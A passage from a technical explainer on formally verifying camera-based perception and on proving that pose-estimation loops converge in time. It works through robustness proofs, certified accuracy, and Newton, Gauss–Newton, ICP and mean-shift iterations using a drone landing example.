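Suppose the true box is 10 pixels wide and 10 pixels high, and bound propagation shows that each edge of the predicted box stays within 1 pixel of the true edge. The shared area is then at least 8 × 8 = 64 square pixels. The predicted box covers at most 12 × 12 = 144 square pixels, so the two boxes together cover at most 100 + 144 − 64 = 180. The guaranteed overlap is therefore only 64/180, or about 0.36, which is too low for the proof to succeed.

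This calculation has the same flaw as the interval calculation for the small network. It takes the shared area from the smallest possible box and the combined area from the largest, even though no single box can be both. Moving any edge away from its true position, in either direction, reduces the overlap, so the worst case must have every edge at one end of its range. The lowest overlap among those 16 combinations is 64/100 = 0.64, when all four edges move inwards, so the requirement holds.

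Engineers can also start from the overlap they need and use an ordinary verifier to prove that no edge moves by more than 1 pixel. This simple condition on each output implies an overlap of at least 0.64, although a detector can fail it and still have enough overlap.

Detectors add another complication because they produce many candidate boxes and then choose among them. The YOLO network in the competition proposes five boxes in each cell of a 13 by 13 grid, or 845 in all. Its designers avoided the choice by requiring only that at least one box still report the right object with enough confidence, with no minimum overlap. The 66 proofs in the 2026 competition therefore concern a weaker property than the 135 that Elboher, Raviv and colleagues obtained. The designers also replaced most of the original network with a much smaller one and used images of 52 by 52 pixels.

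### Rounding in the deployed network

Most verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but a computer rounds after every step. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). Two processors that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore get different results, and the network on board can give a different output from the verified model.

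Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. For the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues fixed the software version used to replay counterexamples. A counterexample whose output fell short of a violation by at most 0.0001 still earned points but could not overturn another tool's proof. They acknowledge that under these rules, borderline verdicts are repeatable but can still depend on the machine.

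A margin usually solves the problem. In the small network, *y* is at least 0.4, and a rounding error of about 0.0000001 cannot make it negative. If the proof showed only that *y* is at least 0.000000001, rounding on a processor with 32-bit numbers could still make it negative. Some verifiers, including PyRAT when it runs on an ordinary processor, also widen their bounds to allow for their own rounding. Neither precaution covers larger changes, such as compressing the weights to 8 bits to fit a small on-board chip. This produces a different network, which engineers must verify separately.

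### Accuracy lost to provability

Developers can train a network in a way that makes proofs about it easier. They penalise both the error on each training image and an interval bound on the worst error in that image's perturbation set. The network learns weights that keep the intervals narrow, but these weights also limit how finely it can distinguish images.

Ladner and colleagues report results for six networks trained in this way. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proved robustness within 1,000 seconds:

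| Test images and allowed change per pixel | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 of 255 levels | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 of 255 levels | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 of 255 levels | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 of 255 levels | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 of 255 levels | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
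| TinyImageNet, 1 of 255 levels | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

At 8 levels, these networks are far behind the best CIFAR-10 classifier on the RobustBench leaderboard, which scored 93.6% on unaltered images and 75.3% under attack. Part of the gap comes from differences in size and training data, and a score under attack is only an upper limit on the share of images a classifier gets right under every allowed change. But a classifier that is wrong on more than 40% of unaltered images is unusable on a runway, even if its outputs for the other images are proved to hold.

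At 2 levels the loss is smaller, but the verifier's timeouts also lower certified accuracy. The wide network is more accurate than the standard one, yet its certified accuracy is almost 6 points lower because more than twice as many of its cases timed out. If all the unfinished cases were robust, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%. The wide network may therefore be more robust, but α,β-CROWN could not establish that in 1,000 seconds per image.

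## Proving stability under changes in the scene

Elboher and colleagues could prove far more about brightness than about noise because a single number describes each brightness change. Camera movements can also be described with only a few numbers. For example, if the drone drifts 2 cm sideways at a height of 10 m, one number describes the drift, and the picture of the landing pad shifts by one pixel.

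Measured pixel by pixel, however, this is a large change. Moving the edge in the earlier half-dark, half-bright image by one pixel changed 100 pixels by 150 levels each. A perturbation set that allows such changes at every pixel also includes a uniformly grey image with no edge.

The alternative is to define the set of images by what causes them to change. The camera produces the image *g*(*p*) when parameters such as drift, tilt or brightness have the values *p*. The algorithm *f* is stable over a range *P* of parameters if *f*(*g*(*p*)) stays within the allowance for every *p* in *P*. To prove this, engineers compute either all the images *g*(*p*) or a larger set guaranteed to contain them, and pass the result to a network verifier.

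### Altering a single photograph

The simplest *g* shifts, turns or brightens one photograph. Kouvaros and Lomuscio wrote such changes as extra layers in front of the network and translated the layers and the network into a mixed-integer program. Brightness and contrast changes turn a pixel value *x* into μ*x* + ν. The photograph fixes *x*, so the formula is linear in μ and ν and the encoding is exact. For shifts, the program has one switch for every allowed whole-pixel shift and requires exactly one to be on. Shifts of up to 1 pixel in each direction need 9 switches, and shifts of up to 9 pixels need 361. Fractional shifts blend neighbouring pixels, which would have required too many switches, so Kouvaros and Lomuscio instead let every pixel vary within a fixed radius after the shift.

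The tests used a small network for handwritten digits and 100 images that it labelled correctly. For shifts of up to 9 pixels, the solver settled 90 images within 200 seconds each and found a counterexample for every one. It proved at most 7 of the 100 images robust to any one type of change. Some of the counts are hard to reconcile. The solver proved seven images robust when the digit shrank by factors of 2 to 9, but none for factors of 2 to 7, where it left only five images unsettled. An image that is robust over the wider range is also robust over the narrower one, so the solver should have proved at least two of the seven robust there if the tests used the same images and settings.

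*Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) presents VeriVis, a tool that tests a network on every distinct image a change can produce, without analysing the network itself. Pixel positions and grey levels are whole numbers, so a continuous change produces only finitely many different images. Raising the brightness by anything up to 10 levels gives at most 11 images. A tiny rotation usually leaves every rounded pixel position where it was, so VeriVis works out the angles at which the image changes and tests one angle from each interval between them. Rotating a 299 by 299 pixel image by up to 2 degrees either way requires at most 95,496 tests.

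If one run of the network takes 10 milliseconds, those tests take about 16 minutes per photograph. Combining the rotation with the 11 brightness levels would require over a million runs, so enumeration suits changes with only one or two parameters. But it works on any system that accepts images. Pei and colleagues applied it to 15 systems, including commercial image services and networks for self-driving cars. They verified about 32% of the test images on average, and found up to 65 times as many violations as gradient-based searches did.

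Both methods give results that are certain, and they require no knowledge of the scene beyond the photograph. But they ignore depth. When a camera moves sideways, near objects shift further across the image than distant ones, and surfaces that were hidden come into view. Altering a photograph therefore imitates a camera that turns in place, or one that views a very distant scene, better than one that moves past nearby objects. Even when a real camera only turns, it records new light at each angle, so its pixels will differ slightly from those the software calculates.

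### Images from a region of space

Verifying a system under real camera movement requires a three-dimensional model of the scene. *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* (Habeeb, Deka and colleagues) uses scenes built from coloured triangles, as in computer graphics, and a drone whose camera always points in the same direction. The rendering method first finds the pixel in which each corner of a triangle lands, then fills in the triangle from those pixels. The image therefore stays the same until some corner crosses a pixel border. A region of space without such crossings is called an image-invariant region, and running the network once gives its output for every camera position in that region.

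These regions are small. At a height of 10 m, one pixel of the example drone's camera covers 2 cm of ground, so one corner crosses 50 pixel borders when the drone moves 1 m sideways. With 300 corners, the crossings can divide that metre into up to 15,000 pieces, and movement in the other two directions divides the space further. The method worked in scenes with about 100 triangles.

Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues, in *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, accept some imprecision to handle larger scenes. An interval image stores, for each pixel, ranges of red, green and blue that include every value the camera could record there from anywhere in the region. Finding the narrowest possible ranges would require computing every image first, so Habeeb and colleagues instead extend the ordinary rendering method to work with ranges, including ranges of distance,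 because the nearest surface determines a pixel's colour. Rendering a whole range of camera positions in this way is also called abstract rendering. A network verifier then finds every decision the network could make on the interval image. If it finds too many decisions, the tool divides the region and tries again. The tool handled scenes with tens of thousands of edges.

The two marks on the landing pad show why dividing helps. Suppose the drone, at 10 m, may drift up to 4 cm to either side. Each mark then shifts by up to 2 pixels, and the interval image records that the pixels near its edges may be bright or dark. Because it does not record that both marks shift together, it includes images in which the left mark moves left and the right mark moves right, and the separation can be anything from 96 to 104 pixels. The computed height then lies between 9.62 and 10.42 m, even though sideways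 drift does not change the separation. Dividing the drift into four ranges, each 2 cm wide, narrows the result to between 9.90 and 10.10 m.

Invariant regions and interval images give certain guarantees, but they require a complete model of the scene, with the shape, position and colour of every surface. The model fixes the colours, so a proof for one scene does not cover a change in sunlight or a moving shadow.

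### Bounds that depend on the movement

Another remedy is to bound each pixel by a formula instead of a fixed range, as linear relaxation does for the units of a network. As a mark moves right by *t* pixels, with *t* between 0 and 1, a pixel at its left edge darkens from 200 to 50 and the pixel just beyond its right edge brightens from 50 to 200. Their values are 200 − 150*t* and 50 + 150*t*, which always add up to 250. Fixed ranges would only bound the sum between 100 and 400.

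DeepG, a tool from 2019, computes linear bounds of this kind for rotations, shifts and other changes to a photograph. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) describes how DeepG samples the possible changes to obtain candidate bounds, then refines those bounds until they are certain to hold. Semantify-NN passes the transformation through an ordinary network verifier, which often gives loose bounds. For camera motion, NNLander-VeriF derives constraints on the image directly from a range of camera poses, but it allows only one rotation and translation for the whole view.

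In many scenes, objects move separately. Estornell and colleagues divide the image into objects and give each one a mask *m*, which is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. With one object in front of a background, each pixel is

*m* × object + (1 − *m*) × background.

More objects go on top in the same way. DeepG bounds each object's pixels and mask as linear functions of that object's movement. Linear relaxation then bounds the products in the formula, and the result goes to the network verifier.

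They tested the method on three simulated tasks: a cart that balances a pole, a pendulum, and a two-link arm. The arm needs separate movements because its second link both turns and moves with the end of the first. On a computer with an Nvidia 4090 graphics card, bounding the images took 0.36 seconds for the pendulum at 25 by 25 pixels and 26 seconds for the arm at 100 by 100. The final bounds tended to be looser at higher resolution, but each resolution had its own trained network, so resolution may not be the cause.

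The guarantee is certain if the background, the masks and the link between the vehicle's state and each object's movement are exactly right. Estornell and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement suits simulations and that real vehicles would need a further guarantee.

### From the image back to the pose

With a mathematical model of the camera and the target, engineers can prove that an estimate is close to the true value, not just stable. Suppose the centres of the two marks fall in pixels 100 apart in the drone's image. Each centre can be up to half a pixel from the middle of its pixel, so the true separation is between 99 and 101 pixels, and the true height is between 9.90 and 10.10 m.

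Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026), in *Perception with Guarantees*, do the same for all six unknowns of a pose. Their target is an object of known shape made of flat polygons, such as a road sign or the markings on a runway. The image is black and white and comes from an event camera, which reports changes in brightness and is therefore sensitive to edges. The method has four steps:

1. Before operation, divide the range of possible poses into boxes. For each box, compute a region of the image that is certain to contain each corner of the target, and from these regions the largest area that the target could cover.
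2. When an image arrives, discard every box whose area does not contain the target's lit pixels.
3. In each remaining box, use the fact that every corner must lie in a lit pixel within its region. Remove the poses that would put a corner anywhere else.
4. Return all the poses that are left.

The regions in the first step depend on sines and cosines of the camera's angles. The method replaces these with simple formulas and an error allowance. For example, for an angle *x* between 30 and 90 degrees, sin *x* is within about 0.06 of 0.485*x* + 0.298, with *x* in radians. All the corners depend on the same six unknowns, so the method combines the restrictions from different corners instead of treating the corners as moving independently.

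Ladner and colleagues tested it on 100 simulated poses of a landing aircraft for each of three runway markings, and on 138 real images of a slow-vehicle sign between 0.5 and 1.5 m from the camera. A motion-capture system measured the true poses for the real images. The last column gives the average share of the original range of poses, by volume, that remained:

| Target | Images | Time per image | Share of poses left |
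|---|---|---|---|
| Runway number "30" | Simulated, 200 × 200 pixels | 2.8 s | 0.16% |
| Runway letter "R" | Simulated, 200 × 200 pixels | 2.1 s | 0.30% |
| Runway stripes | Simulated, 200 × 200 pixels | 2.1 s | 0.64% |
| Sign, raw images | Real, 640 × 480 pixels | 3.4 s | 5.5% |
| Sign, after noise removal | Real, 640 × 480 pixels | 2.1 s | 1.2% |

The returned set contained the true pose every time. The run times, measured for a MATLAB program on a laptop processor, are more than 60 times as long as the 33 milliseconds between frames. Preparing the boxes for the runway markings took between 10 minutes and almost 2 hours.

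A small share of the volume can still leave a wide range in each dimension, because a pose has six dimensions. If the set shrank equally in every direction, 1.2% of the volume would still leave about 48% of each range. For the sign, that would be almost half a metre of uncertainty in its distance. The real sets have other shapes, but a pilot still cannot judge from volume alone how far off the position could be.

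This guarantee is certain under stated assumptions. The target must be fully visible and the only object in view. Noise may change at most 1% of the pixels in the sign images, a limit that Ladner and colleagues chose by experiment, and must not switch off pixels along the target's edges. Dirt on a sign could violate the last condition, and the method could not detect that the true pose might then lie outside its answer.

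### A trained estimator with an error limit

In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) use a neural network to estimate the pose, which makes estimation much faster. They first write the camera and a flat target as a program with the structure of a neural network. Its weights come from the focal length and the target's dimensions, so it needs no training. For any pose, it calculates where the corners of each polygon appear in the image and switches on every pixel inside the polygon.

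This image model supplies the training images for a second network, the estimator, which learns to recover the pose. Santa Cruz and colleagues then test the estimator at every point of a grid of poses. Their theorem limits the error at all poses, including those between grid points, to

(δ + η)(*L*₁*L*₂ + 1) + ε.

Here ε is the largest error on the grid, η is the grid spacing, and δ is the greatest distance between two poses that give the same image. *L*₁ and *L*₂ are the Lipschitz constants of the image model and the estimator. If noise changes up to *n* pixels, the limit grows by *L*₂√*n*.

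For the sign, the grid has 1.58 million poses, spaced 50 mm and 5 degrees apart. With δ = 0, *L*₁ = 1 and *L*₂ = 0.1651, the position limit is 50 × 1.1651 + 375.4, or about 434 mm:

| Target | Distance from camera | Largest error on the grid | Stated limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-vehicle sign | 0.35–1.5 m | 375 mm and 16.0° | 434 mm and 21.8° |
| Runway markings, scaled down to 30 × 10 cm | 1.2–4 m | 1,963 mm and 24.5° | 2,033 mm and 31.5° |

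These limits are loose. An error of 2 m is half the greatest distance at which the runway markings appeared. Typical errors were much smaller, with a median of 57 mm for the sign, but a standard geometric solver with random sampling had a median of 3.7 mm. However, that solver gave a usable pose in only 84% of cases, and its rotation was sometimes off by more than 60 degrees because the sign looks the same after a 120-degree turn. The estimator avoided this error partly because its range of poses excluded such turns.

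The proof behind the limits also has a gap. The theorem requires a finite Lipschitz constant for the image model, and Santa Cruz and colleagues use the value 1 without deriving it. But pixels in a black-and-white image flip abruptly as the pose changes. Two poses on either side of a flip give images at least 1 apart, however close the poses are, so no finite constant is possible. Santa Cruz and colleagues also found δ = 0 by checking that no two poses on the grid gave the same image, although poses much closer together do give the same image.

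The estimator's constant is doubtful too. The distance between two black-and-white images of 640 by 480 pixels is at most √307,200, or about 554. With a constant of 0.1651 mm per unit of image distance, the estimator's output could vary by at most about 9 cm, yet it tracked the sign over about a metre. The constant must be in some other unit, although the calculation treats it as millimetres.

Without the theorem, the exhaustive test still covers every grid point, but it does not cover the 50 mm between neighbouring points. The other simulated tests also used grid poses. One could get a valid limit by bounding how much the image can change within each grid cell, for example with the enclosures that Ladner and colleagues compute, and multiplying that bound by a correct constant for the estimator.

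Santa Cruz and colleagues also used an event camera to record 1,320 frames of the runway markings with other objects in view. For each of 27 small ranges of poses, a mask blacked out every pixel where the markings could not appear. They show results for 12 frames, all with errors within the stated limits. On an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, the estimator processed all 27 masked images in 4.2 milliseconds, fast enough for 30 frames a second. At the speeds they measured, generating the grid images beforehand takes about 1.5 hours for the sign and 50 hours for the runway markings. Each real image also averages ten frames, each containing 100 milliseconds of data, so a fast vehicle's pose would change while the image formed.

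### Learned image generators

When a scene includes things nobody has exact dimensions for, such as grass, worn paint or a crowded street, researchers can train a generator network to simulate the camera. The generator learns from photographs to produce a plausible image for a given vehicle position. A few extra inputs can account for other differences, such as lighting. Joining the generator to the perception network gives one larger network with a handful of inputs instead of thousands of pixels, and an ordinary verifier can check it over a range of positions.

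The proof then covers the images the generator produces. Estornell and colleagues object that these may not include every image the real camera could record, so the result may not be a true outer bound. If no training photograph showed a wet runway with reflections, the generator may never produce such an image, and a proof over all the generator's inputs would then not cover it.

When the target's dimensions are known, engineers can answer the objection by deriving the image model from geometry, as Santa Cruz and colleagues did. They report only that their model's images of the sign closely resemble real camera images. Even a small mismatch matters when a method requires each corner to lie in a lit pixel. Ladner and colleagues can allow for some of this mismatch by also treating the focal length and the target's shape as ranges, which enlarges the set of possible poses but keeps the guarantee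 certain.

The usual defence of learned generators and full simulations is that their results carry over to the real world well enough to be useful. Habeeb and colleagues cite Fremont and colleagues, who repeated simulated driving scenarios on a real track. On the track, 93.3% of the behaviours that were safe in simulation remained safe, and 62.5% of the unsafe ones remained unsafe. This supports using a generator to find faults, since engineers can check each suspected fault on the real vehicle. It is weaker support for a safety proof, because about one safe result in fifteen did not carry over.

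Engineers can also measure the mismatch and add it to the proved limit. Suppose a verifier proves that the drone's height estimate is within 10 cm of the truth on every generated image. The engineers then take 999 photographs at known positions and compare the estimate for each photograph with the estimate for the generated image at the same position. If 990 of these differences are at most 15 cm, the estimate for the next photograph has at least a 99% chance of being within 25 cm of the truth, if that photograph is taken under the same conditions as the others. This is a form of conformal prediction, so the overall guarantee is statistical.

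But engineers who know the true positions of 999 photographs could measure the height errors directly and get the same kind of guarantee without a generator. The proof improves on direct measurement only if the mismatch between real and generated images varies less from place to place than the height error does. Engineers would have to show this separately for each generator.

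## What it means for an estimation loop to converge in time

A neural network carries out the same number of operations on every image, so its running time hardly varies. A refinement loop is different, because the number of corrections depends on the image and on the first guess. Engineers often call such a loop convergent, but the word can stand for at least five claims:

1. The loop stops, which means that it meets its stopping test after finitely many steps.
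2. Its estimates settle, which means that they approach one value ever more closely.
3. The estimates settle on the right answer. For a loop, this is the exact solution for the measured data, which weak geometry or false matches can still put far from the truth.
4. The error shrinks at a known rate, for example by half at every step.
5. An adequate answer is ready by a deadline.

A controller needs an adequate answer by the deadline, and the other four claims do not guarantee one. For example, the drone's original correction rule moves the guess by 5 cm for every pixel of mismatch. Suppose the drone is at 100 m, where the marks are 10 pixels apart, and the first guess is 80 m. If the loop stops once a correction is smaller than 5 cm, it stops after about 135 corrections, at 90.9 m. The mismatch is then just under one pixel, but the estimate is still 9 m too low.

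A stricter test solves that problem. If the loop continues until a correction is smaller than 0.25 mm, it ends within 5 cm of the right height. Each correction removes at least 0.5% of the remaining error, so the minimum rate of convergence is also known. But the loop now needs about 1,155 corrections. Even at 0.05 ms each, they take 58 ms, so the loop doesn't finish before the next frame arrives at 33 ms.

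### Newton's method from three starting points

Newton's method usually needs far fewer steps. It replaces the mismatch 1000/*h* − *s* by its tangent at the current guess and moves to the height at which the tangent is zero. The slope of the mismatch is −1000/*h*², so

new *h* = *h* + (*h*²/1000) × (1000/*h* − *s*) = *h*(2 − *sh*/1000).

The right height is 1000/*s*, so the relative error of a guess is *e* = 1 − *sh*/1000. Substituting *sh*/1000 = 1 − *e* into the update gives

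new *e* = 1 − (1 − *e*)(1 + *e*) = *e*².

Each step squares the relative error. An error of 10% becomes 1%, then 0.01%. But squaring makes a number smaller only if it lies between −1 and 1. With the drone at 10 m and *s* = 100 pixels, three first guesses lead to very different results:

| Steps taken | Start at 15 m | Start at 20 m | Start at 25 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 m | 0 m | −12.5 m |
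| 2 | 9.375 m | 0 m | −40.6 m |
| 3 | 9.961 m | 0 m | −246 m |
| 4 | 9.9998 m | 0 m | −6,558 m |

An estimate that starts at 15 m has an initial relative error of −0.5 and comes within 5 cm of the right height in three steps. One that starts at 25 m has an initial relative error of −1.5, and the error grows at every step.

The start at 20 m is the most dangerous because the loop appears to work. The estimate reaches zero, which is a fixed point of the update, so the next correction is zero and the loop passes any test for small corrections. The program then reports a height of 0 m, and a controller that uses this value will behave as if the drone had landed.

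The basin of convergence is the set of starting values from which the loop reaches the desired fixed point. Here it contains every height above zero and below twice the true height, so it shrinks as the drone descends. A program that always starts with an estimate of 10 m works while the drone is above 5 m and fails at 5 m or below.

No fixed number of steps is enough for every start in the basin. A start at 19.9 m needs 10 steps to come within 5 cm of the true height, and a start one micrometre below 20 m needs 26. If the first guess is always within 50% of the true height, however, three steps reduce the relative error to 0.4% or less. Three is then an iteration bound, a number of steps that is sufficient for every allowed start and input. Finding such a bound for a full pose is harder and requires separate methods.

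### From a number of steps to a deadline

An iteration bound becomes a time limit when engineers multiply it by the longest time that one step can take:

longest time for the loop = iteration bound × worst-case time per iteration.

The total time also includes any work before and after the loop. The worst-case execution time of a piece of code is the longest it can take on given hardware. It can be much longer than the average, because the processor has to wait when data are not in its fast memory and because other programs use the same hardware. Suppose the detector leaves 13 ms for a loop of at most 10 steps. If a step usually takes 1 ms but can take 1.5 ms, the loop usually finishes within 10 ms but can take 15 ms and miss the deadline.

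Timing the code on many images may miss the worst case. To get an upper limit on the running time, an engineer has to analyse the program together with a model of the processor. The analysis also needs limits on anything that changes the amount of work in a step. A step that processes 2,000 points takes longer than one that processes 200, so the software must limit the number of points. Any loop inside a step, such as a search for a suitable step length, also needs its own limit.

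### When the loop reaches its cap

The easiest way to meet a deadline is to cap the number of corrections. This guarantees that the loop stops, but not that the answer is adequate. With a cap of 50, the original rule would return about 85 m for the drone at 100 m.

*A Region-based Gauss-Newton Approach to Real-Time Monocular Multiple Object Tracking* (Tjaden, Schwanecke and colleagues, 2018) describes a trade-off between speed and convergence in PWP3D, a program that tracks a known object by aligning its predicted outline with the image. PWP3D ran at 20 to 25 frames a second on a graphics processor. It used a fixed number of iterations to keep up with the camera, which caused convergence problems. Its developers also had to tune four step sizes by experiment for every object.

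Later trackers replaced the simple gradient steps with a method that uses curvature, and worked from coarse images to fine ones. One of them ran at 50 to 100 frames a second on a laptop and handled fast rotation better. Tjaden and colleagues improved the method further and report results within about 16 ms per object. If the times for separate objects add up, the tracker can just process two objects between frames at 30 frames a second, but not three. The 16 ms is a measured time, not a proven limit, so some frames could take longer.

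A program that reaches its cap should therefore report this to the controller, which cannot distinguish a finished estimate from an unfinished one if it receives only a number. The program should also return a limit on the remaining error if it can calculate one. This is easy for the two marks, because *e* = 1 − *sh*/1000 contains only the measured separation *s* and the current guess *h*. With *s* = 10 and a guess of 85 m, the program can calculate that the guess is 15% too low.

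A full pose has no such formula. The size of the next proposed correction roughly indicates the remaining error, but only if the method is working properly near the solution. A small mismatch in pixels is poor evidence of accuracy in a weak direction, as the 9 m error at 100 m showed. When the program has no trustworthy limit on the error, it can report that it has no new pose. The controller can then briefly extrapolate from the last accepted pose and the vehicle's speed, with a growing allowance for error, before switching to a safe action such as hovering. The program should not start the next frame from the rejected estimate without checking it, since that estimate may lie outside the basin.

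### Gauss–Newton can move away from the solution

Most pose refinement uses the Gauss–Newton method or a variant. The method approximates each mismatch as a linear function near the current estimate, solves the resulting least-squares problem exactly, and repeats. With two marks there is one mismatch and one unknown, so Gauss–Newton takes the same steps as Newton's method.

With more measurements than unknowns, some mismatch usually remains even at the best estimate. *Local convergence analysis of Gauss-Newton's method under majorant condition* (2010) shows that the size of this mismatch affects whether Gauss-Newton converges and how fast. If the mismatch is zero, the error near the solution after each step is roughly proportional to the square of the previous error, as in Newton's method. If it is small, the error shrinks by a roughly constant factor at each step. If it is large, the method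 may not converge, however close to the solution it starts.

An example from *4DVAR by ensemble Kalman smoother* (2013), a paper on combining forecasts with observations, makes the failure easy to follow. The problem has two unknowns, but a heavy penalty keeps them almost equal, so the sum to minimise is in effect

(*x* − 2)² + (3 + *x*³)².

The cost ½[(*x* − 2)² + (3 + *x*³)²] has a minimum near *x* = 0.415. Starting at 0.42, Gauss–Newton moves to 0.383, then 0.608, then −0.372. The method approximates each mismatch by a straight line, which leaves out the bend in 3 + *x*³, and that mismatch is still about 3.07 at the minimum. Gauss–Newton therefore uses a curvature of about 1.27 instead of the true 8.91, and its steps near the minimum are seven times too long. In camera problems, false matches or a wrong model of the target can leave similarly large mismatches.

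The Levenberg–Marquardt method adds a positive number to the curvature, which shortens the steps. With these shorter steps, the estimates in the paper's test appeared to converge to the minimum that Gauss–Newton had missed. But the sum is about 11.9 there, higher than the 11.5 at another minimum near *x* = −1.33, so the method did not find the best answer.

Another common remedy is a line search, which keeps the direction of the Gauss–Newton step and chooses a length that reduces the sum sufficiently. This usually helps, but *The divergence of the BFGS and Gauss Newton Methods* (2013) constructs a problem in which the method diverges even though the search finds the lowest point along every line. The step lengths shrink towards zero. Such a problem may never arise in a real camera system, but it rules out a general proof based on the line search alone.

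### Steady improvement towards a wrong alignment

Iterative closest point (ICP) is a loop for aligning two sets of points, such as a new depth scan and a stored map. It matches each scanned point to the nearest map point, moves the scan to minimise the sum of squared distances between matched points, and repeats until the matches stop changing.

The sum falls every time the scan moves, so the loop can never return to an earlier set of matches. The number of possible sets is finite, so the loop must stop. This proof gives no useful limit on how long this takes, because 100 scanned points and 100 map points allow 100¹⁰⁰ sets of matches.

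In *On the ICP algorithm*, Ezra, Sharir and Efrat (2006) found much better bounds for the version that shifts the scan without rotating it. The number of iterations is at most polynomial in the number of points, *n*. For points on a line, the bound grows as *n*², and they constructed inputs that need on the order of *n* log *n* iterations. Ignoring constant factors, the *n*² bound allows a million iterations for 1,000 points, which would take almost 17 minutes at 1 ms each.

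*Smoothed analysis of the ICP algorithm for arbitrary probability distributions* (Schmit, 2020) describes the worst-case upper bound for ICP as exponential. A bound can be polynomial in the number of points and still be exponential in the number of dimensions. In practice the loop is much faster, and David Arthur and Sergei Vassilvitskii explained why with a smoothed analysis. They added Gaussian noise to the points of an arbitrary input and showed that the expected running time is then polynomial. Schmit extended the result to other kinds of noise. These results imply that very slow runs are unlikely on noisy sensor data, but an expected time is an average and does not limit the time for any one frame.

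A loop can improve its fit at every step and still stop at the wrong alignment. Suppose a map contains five runway lights at 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 m, and a drone sees all five but places them 6 m too far along, at 6, 16, 26, 36 and 46 m. The loop matches each one to the nearest map light, at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 40 m. These are on average 2 m further along, so the loop shifts the scan to 8, 18, 28, 38 and 48 m. The matches stay the same and the average offset is now zero, so the loop stops. The sum of squared distances has fallen from 100 to 80 m², but the position error has grown from 6 m to 8 m.

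### The gap in the mean-shift proof

Mean shift is a loop that moves an estimate to a peak in the density of a set of points. In tracking, the points can be pixels whose colours match the target. Each iteration moves the estimate to the average position of the pixels around it, weighted by a function called the kernel, which usually gives nearer pixels more weight.

Under common conditions on the kernel, the density at the estimate never falls and cannot rise above a fixed limit, so the density values converge. Yamasaki and Tanaka (2023), in *Convergence Analysis of Mean Shift*, stress that this does not prove that the positions, which a tracker needs, also converge.

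One widely cited proof was meant to show that the positions converge, but Aliyari Ghassabeh (2014) points out in *On the Convergence of the Mean Shift Algorithm in the One-Dimensional Space* that a crucial step is incorrect. Yamasaki and Tanaka trace the error to a wrong inequality. Steps that shrink towards zero don't guarantee convergence. If a loop moves by 1 m, then 1/2 m, then 1/3 m and so on in the same direction, the total distance grows without limit. A test for steps below 5 cm would stop this loop at the 21st step, although its estimates never settle.

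Later work repaired the theory for particular kernels. Aliyari Ghassabeh proved convergence for points on a line. In higher dimensions, other researchers proved it for the Gaussian kernel and for the Epanechnikov kernel, which makes the loop finish in finitely many steps. Yamasaki and Tanaka extended the proof to a wider class of kernels and bounded the worst-case rate.

The rate of convergence depends on how flat the peak is. At an ordinary rounded peak, a Gaussian kernel shrinks the error by a roughly constant factor per step. If the density falls only with the fourth power of the distance from the peak, the step size is proportional to the cube of that distance, and an estimate ten times as accurate takes about a hundred times as many steps. The flatness of a tracker's next peak is not known in advance, so even a guarantee of convergence on every image does not limit how long the loop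 will take.

### All the resting points of a camera-guided robot

In image-based visual servoing, a robot moves its camera until chosen points appear at the desired places in the image, so every correction is a physical movement. Proofs about such systems usually aim to show asymptotic stability, as Malis and Chaumette (2002) explain in *Theoretical improvements in the stability analysis of … visual servoing methods*. A resting point is asymptotically stable if the system approaches it from nearby starts as time goes to infinity. Stability is local if this holds for starts in some small neighbourhood, and global if it holds for every start. Neither kind guarantees convergence by a particular time. Malis and Chaumette also note that the robot can fail even if the error decreases at every iteration, because the target may leave the camera's view.

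For decades, researchers knew that image-based servoing could come to rest at a wrong pose, but could not list all the poses where this might happen. Colotti, García Fontán and colleagues (2024), in *Determination of All Stable and Unstable Equilibria for Image-Point-Based Visual Servoing*, computed them for several targets. They wrote the condition for zero movement as polynomial equations in the image positions and depths of the points, and added equations that fix the distances between the points. An algebraic solver then found every solution. The table gives the results for controllers that know the exact depth of every point:

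| Target of four points | Desired view | Stable resting poses | Unstable resting poses | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not in one plane | Square on to one face | 2 | 2 | 22.9 hours |
| Not in one plane | Arbitrary | 2 | 2 | 34.7 hours |
| Flat, irregular | Tilted | 2 | 2 | 25.2 hours |
| Flat, irregular | Parallel to the target | 1 | 1 | 2.7 hours |
| Rectangle | Parallel and centred | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1.7 hours |
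| Square | Parallel and centred | 1 | 0 | 13 minutes |

When there are two stable poses, one is wrong. The unstable poses are saddles, which attract the camera from some directions and repel it in others, and they lie on the border between the two basins of attraction. Colotti and colleagues simulated 1,000 starts within 1 cm and half a degree of each saddle, and about half ended at the wrong pose. When a real robot began from the same pose each time, tiny imprecisions determined where it ended up. Colotti and colleagues chose these starts to be near the border, so they do not show how often a typical start fails. The size of the basin is still an open question.

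The square has only one resting pose, but convergence is still not global. If the camera starts with a half turn around its viewing axis, it backs away from the target indefinitely. A different controller, which uses fixed values calculated at the desired pose, had no wrong stable pose in any tested case, but some runs failed because the camera came so close to the target that one point's depth reached zero.

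These results also apply to loops that refine a pose estimate without moving anything. With exact depths, a pose is a resting pose exactly when it is a stationary point of the summed squared image mismatch. A program that refines a pose from the same four points by least squares therefore has the same wrong fixed point. The computation behind these results takes hours, but an engineer needs to do it only once for a given target and desired view. With exact depths, it is so far limited to four points.

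### How many random samples are enough?

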